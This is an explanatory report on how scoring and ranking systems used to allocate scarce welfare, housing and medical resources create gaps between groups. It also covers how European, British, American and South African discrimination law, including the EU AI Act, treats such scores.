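Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues don't report results by group, but adding places and collecting more data help different people. Extra places go first to people who just missed the cut-off, and rarely to households without a scorecard. More scorecards can help those households right away if enumerators go to the areas they previously missed. In the German case, people who have never dealt with the agency have no history there, so a model that relies on history alone could disadvantage young people and recent immigrants.

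### What ranking does when places are scarce

The racial gap in vulnerability scores showed that a group's relative disadvantage can grow as places become scarcer. Moon and Guha (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that ranking itself can cause this, even if everyone at the same priority level has the same chance of getting a place.

One example uses figures from a large North American city where refugees in shelters are more likely than other residents to be there as families. If the city houses 5% of the shelter population and puts all families ahead of single adults, 5.5% of refugees get housing, compared with 4.4% of others. An official may see this as a gap of about one percentage point, while to someone waiting, refugees appear to have a 26% better chance.

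Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults reduces that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily, and the comparison doesn't show which policy is fairer. If families suffer more from living in a shelter, reserving places for single adults means giving some places to people who need them less.

The relative gap becomes extreme when one group is almost absent from the top of the ranking. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, extra places that add one percentage point to both cut the ratio from 40 to about 20 but leave the gap at 39 points. A lottery would remove the gap at any budget, but Moon and Guha acknowledge that it may be unacceptable when some people's needs are much greater than others'.

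### Targeting or paying everyone

Giving everyone the same amount removes the ranking. In the electricity example, suppose half of all households have electricity and a programme pays $100 to every household that scores below the $60 poverty line. It would pay 11.6% of all households, including about 47% of poor households without electricity but only 7% of poor households with it. The same transfer budget would give every household $11.60. Households that would have received $100 would lose $88.40, and all others, including the poor households the programme missed, would gain $11.60.

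If the agency also has to buy a $13 scorecard for each household, the scorecards cost more than the transfers. Paying everyone would save that money too, and raise the payment to $24.60.

| Policy | Average for a poor household with electricity | Average for a poor household without | Total reaching the poor, per 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to those who score as poor | $7 | $47 | $770 |
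| Same transfer budget, shared by everyone | $12 | $12 | $220 |
| Transfer and scorecard budgets, shared by everyone | $25 | $25 | $470 |

The argument for targeting is that even an inaccurate score directs much more money to the poor than an equal payment does (last column), and the advantage would be greater if the transfers were larger or each scorecard lasted several years. But with a fixed transfer budget, the poor members of a group receive more on average from equal payments whenever the score selects a smaller share of them than of the whole population (first column). An equal payment also reaches all of them, while the $7 average under targeting comes from paying $100 to a few and nothing to the rest.

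Much of the disagreement is about the size of the budget. If scorecards cost nothing, a programme for everyone would need about three and a half times the transfer budget of a targeted one to give the poor the same total amount. Paying $100 a year to each of Ethiopia's 27.3 million households would cost $2.7 billion. Supporters of universal payments have to show that taxpayers would pay more for a programme that includes them, or that the government could recover the money from richer households through tax. Such a tax is difficult to collect where most work is informal and the government has few income records.

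Paying everyone in a broad category such as children, as Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to do, costs less. It removes prediction error within the category because nobody has to estimate anyone's income, but the choice of category can still favour one group. The family of five would get three child payments and the widow none, and a pension would help her only if she is old enough. The agency also has to decide whom to count and what proof to require. If Jordan limited a child benefit to its citizens, a Jordanian mother whose three children hold their father's nationality would get nothing.

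## When an accurate but unequal score is unlawful

In much of Europe and in South Africa, a score can be illegal discrimination even if it is accurate and ignores group membership. In the United States, several federal agencies have removed rules against unintended racial disparities since December 2025, so these disparities are now much harder to challenge.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

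Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Accuracy is usually no defence. Los Angeles's water and power department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. The statistics were right, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the department couldn't treat each woman as if she were the average woman.

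A score that uses sex as a predictor, as Kenya's premium formula does, is open to the same objection in countries with such a rule. Britain makes an exception that lets an organisation treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The liver score uses patients' ages, so NHS Blood and Transplant could try to defend it on that ground.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 allows such a rule only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving that aim. American courts use a similar test in employment cases, and ask whether another practice would serve the employer as well with less effect on the group.

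In Britain, people can bring a discrimination claim without explaining why a test or score puts their group at a disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court held this in 2017, in a case about a skills test that the Home Office, the interior ministry, required staff to pass before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling matters for vulnerability scores because researchers in Los Angeles couldn't tell whether Black clients' low scores came from differences in what clients disclosed or from questions that suited them poorly.

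### Testing a need score step by step

Suppose a city pays a grant to every household that consumes less than $110 a head per month. Its consumption records are exact, and the score ignores disability. The city says the grant is for people with low living standards, meaning less than $110 a head after the costs of disability. A thousand households apply:

| | No disabled member | Disabled member |
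|---|---|---|
| Households | 800 | 200 |
| Low living standard | 240 | 100 |
| Low consumption, so they get the grant | 240 | 60 |

The 40 households that miss out include the man who consumes $120, of which $25 goes on medicine and transport to a clinic. If he sued under a law that uses the European test and covers disability, a court would go through these steps:

1. Does the same rule apply to everyone? Yes, since the score is consumption divided by household size.
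2. Does it put disabled people at a particular disadvantage? The city can point out that 30% of each group gets the grant. The man can reply that all the poor households without a disabled member get it, but only 60% of those with one. The second comparison is better, because it covers the people the grant is for.
3. Does the city have a legitimate aim? Directing scarce money to poor people is one. Saving money is not enough by itself under EU law.
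4. Is the score an appropriate way to achieve it? Accuracy helps the city here, because every household it pays is poor. A score that picked households more or less at random would fail.
5. Is the score necessary, or would a less unequal one do? The city could ask everyone about disability costs and subtract them. It could also divide disabled people's consumption by 1.28, using the American estimate of extra costs, which would also bring the man below the line. The city might object that claims are hard to check and that 40 more grants would raise spending by 13%. But it could lower the line slightly for everyone to stay within its budget.
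6. Is the harm out of proportion to the benefit? If one more question on a form would solve most of the problem, convenience is a weak reason to leave out 40 of every 100 poor households with a disabled member.

The city would have a weak case. Britain's housing benefit once used a similar formula, which based the number of bedrooms it covered on the number of people in the home. A severely disabled man who needed a room for overnight carers got the same amount as anyone else living alone. In *Burnip v Birmingham City Council* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that this was discrimination and that the government had not justified it.

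The city's choice to divide by household size would be harder to challenge. It disadvantages people who live alone, many of whom are widows. But researchers disagree about how much people save by living together, and a rule that favoured widows would exclude some large families with children. A court is therefore less likely to find a clearly better alternative.

Judges also give governments more freedom over welfare spending than over most other decisions. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a rule that limited some child payments to two children per family, although the limit affected more women than men.

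### When accuracy is not enough

An accurate score is easier to justify than an inaccurate one, but only if it measures the right thing. In the Czech city of Ostrava, about 2% of primary school pupils were Roma, yet Roma children made up more than half of pupils in special schools for children with learning difficulties. The government defended the placements with the results of psychological tests. In *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found indirect discrimination, partly because of the danger that the tests were biased against Roma children, which correct marking would not have removed.

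A justification can also fail if a less unequal alternative is available. The American hospital's cost predictions were accurate, but predicting avoidable cost would have served the aim of saving money better and selected more Black patients. Under the European test, the hospital would struggle to show that it needed to use total cost. Los Angeles would find its old vulnerability score even harder to defend, because the replacement was more accurate and less unequal.

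The surgery example is much easier to defend, because a single cut-off saves nine more patients than treating equal shares of men and women. If the hospital's aim is to save as many lives as possible, no alternative achieves it as well. A claimant would have to argue that the aim is not legitimate, or that saving nine more patients does not justify the gap between men and women.

### European and British law

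EU equality law covers different kinds of aid for different groups. The Racial Equality Directive applies to social protection, healthcare and housing. A separate directive from 2000 covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, but only at work, and it excludes payments from state benefit schemes. The man with clinic costs therefore couldn't use either directive and would need to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

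The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination already banned under EU law. Public authorities must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act sets no limit on the gap between groups, so whether a gap is lawful still depends on equality law.

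Those duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An agency can keep using an older system without meeting them unless someone significantly changes its design, although the original Act required public authorities to comply by August 2030. If officials wrote all of a formula's rules by hand, it isn't an AI system under the Act, even if its results are unequal.

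The 2026 regulation already allows agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Previously the Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. An agency must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The regulation doesn't require agencies to check for such biases.

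Britain's Equality Act 2010 places a public sector equality duty on public authorities, which must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by never checking whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse. An agency that buys a welfare score from a contractor would likewise have to check it for bias, even if the contractor keeps its workings secret. But the duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions, so an authority that investigates a gap properly and has a good justification can keep the score.

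### Race in American law

The US Constitution prohibits intentional racial discrimination by governments, but not unequal results alone. The Supreme Court decided this in 1976, in a case about a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed more often. In 1979 the Court upheld a preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men, ruling that knowing about a disparity doesn't amount to intending it.

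Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most hospitals and state welfare agencies. For about fifty years, federal regulations also prohibited neutral criteria with discriminatory effects. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that prohibition from its regulations on 10 December 2025, following an executive order from President Trump. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the health department, HHS, followed on 23 July. The Department of Education (2026) published its version a day later.

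The Department of Justice argues that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to consider race so that they can even out the results. Defenders of the old rules can point to the hospital's cost score, which put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones although nobody appears to have intended it.

The immediate effect on lawsuits is small. The lawyers Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) explain in *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI. That left federal agencies as the only enforcers, and they have now given up that role. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, alongside other evidence. A patient would need to show that the hospital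 chose its score at least partly because the score excluded Black people.

Other laws still cover some scores. The Fair Housing Act could apply to scores that allocate homes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and an agency can't overturn that ruling by changing its own regulations. Illinois law also prohibits government criteria with racially discriminatory effects.

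### Disability in American law

American law is stricter about measures that place a lower value on disabled people's lives. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation headed *Value assessment methods* bars organisations funded by HHS from limiting anyone's access to a service with a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability".

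The rule covers the quality-adjusted score that ranked the patient with a spinal injury last for a liver, so an American hospital with federal funding couldn't use it that way. A score that counts every added year equally would avoid the problem. It is less clear how the rule applies when a disability shortens someone's life, since such a score then counts fewer years without discounting any of them.

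According to the law firm Groom, the rule is broader than an earlier limit on quality-adjusted life years, which applies mainly to Medicare. But it doesn't prohibit any particular method. *HHS Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, notes that HHS decided against listing which methods are allowed. An agency can therefore still use quality-adjusted life years in ways that don't put disabled people at a disadvantage.

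On 23 September 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down parts of the 2024 regulations but left this rule in place. The parts it struck down required services for disabled people to be as integrated into the community as possible. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not include the rule on value assessment in its list of affected sections. The American Council of the Blind (ACB, 2026) had reported that the request to the court would leave the rest of the regulations unchanged.

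None of this helps the man with clinic costs, because his grant has nothing to do with extending life. He would have to argue that the score denies disabled people meaningful access to the programme, and *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) is a precedent against him. Tennessee had cut the hospital days its public insurance would cover from 20 a year to 14. About 27% of disabled patients needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of others. The Supreme Court upheld the cut because both groups had access to the same 14 days. A city could make the same argument about a grant that it offers to everyone on the same terms.

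### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

People can also challenge a selection system under a constitutional right to social assistance. South Africa pays its Social Relief of Distress grant, R370 ($23) a month, to about 8 million people. The government automatically checks applicants' incomes against bank accounts and official databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the check could treat any deposit as income, even if it was a loan or money for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people, but only 5.6 million received the grant in 2022.

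The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with living costs and increase the grant over time.

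The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury said expanding the grant would cost up to R139 billion a year, according to *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026). The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills. They had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

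The case is only indirect evidence about welfare scores, because the system checks bank accounts against a rule and doesn't use a model to predict who is poor. The dispute is also largely about mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants told the court that database checks wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that officials rejected 99% of appeals.

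South Africa's constitution could provide two grounds for challenging an accurate score. It prohibits unfair indirect discrimination, and it separately requires the state to take reasonable steps, within its resources, to give people access to social assistance. A claim on the second ground doesn't require proof that one group did worse than another. In *Grootboom* (2000), a case about housing, the Constitutional Court held that a programme can be unreasonable if it ignores the people in most desperate need, even when its overall statistics are good. A group that an accurate score always ranks too low to get help could use this argument, although the government could reply that it can't afford more.

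### Whether an agency may correct for group membership

An agency that finds an unlawful gap might want to adjust one group's scores. This is easiest when the group is disabled people. British law doesn't treat favouring disabled people as discrimination against others, and America's Section 504 protects only disabled people. A city in either country could therefore divide disabled people's consumption by 1.28.

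Adjusting for race or sex is riskier, because it can be direct discrimination against everyone else. If a hospital adds points to each woman's expected gain from surgery, some men will lose their places because of their sex. EU and British law allow "positive action", meaning proportionate measures to overcome a group's disadvantage. But in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. That case was about jobs, but a similar argument applies against giving surgery to patients who would gain less. South Africa's constitution is more permissive and expressly allows measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination.

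In the United States, an agency that gives people points for their race must show that doing so serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few programmes could meet that standard after the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The same test would apply to racial quotas.

It is less clear whether an agency may choose neutral questions to narrow a racial gap, as the researchers in Los Angeles did. Two people who give the same answers get the same score, but the designers considered race when choosing the questions. The Attorney General's July 2025 guidance warns against using neutral criteria as a substitute for race, but it also recommends checking their racial impact. The law firm Pillsbury sees that recommendation as in tension with the Justice Department's retreat from disparate impact.

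Changing the measure for everyone is usually legally safer than adjusting one group's scores. A city can subtract every applicant's medical and transport costs, whether or not they call themselves disabled. A hospital can predict chronic conditions instead of cost to find the sickest patients, a reason that would hold even if all its patients were of one race.
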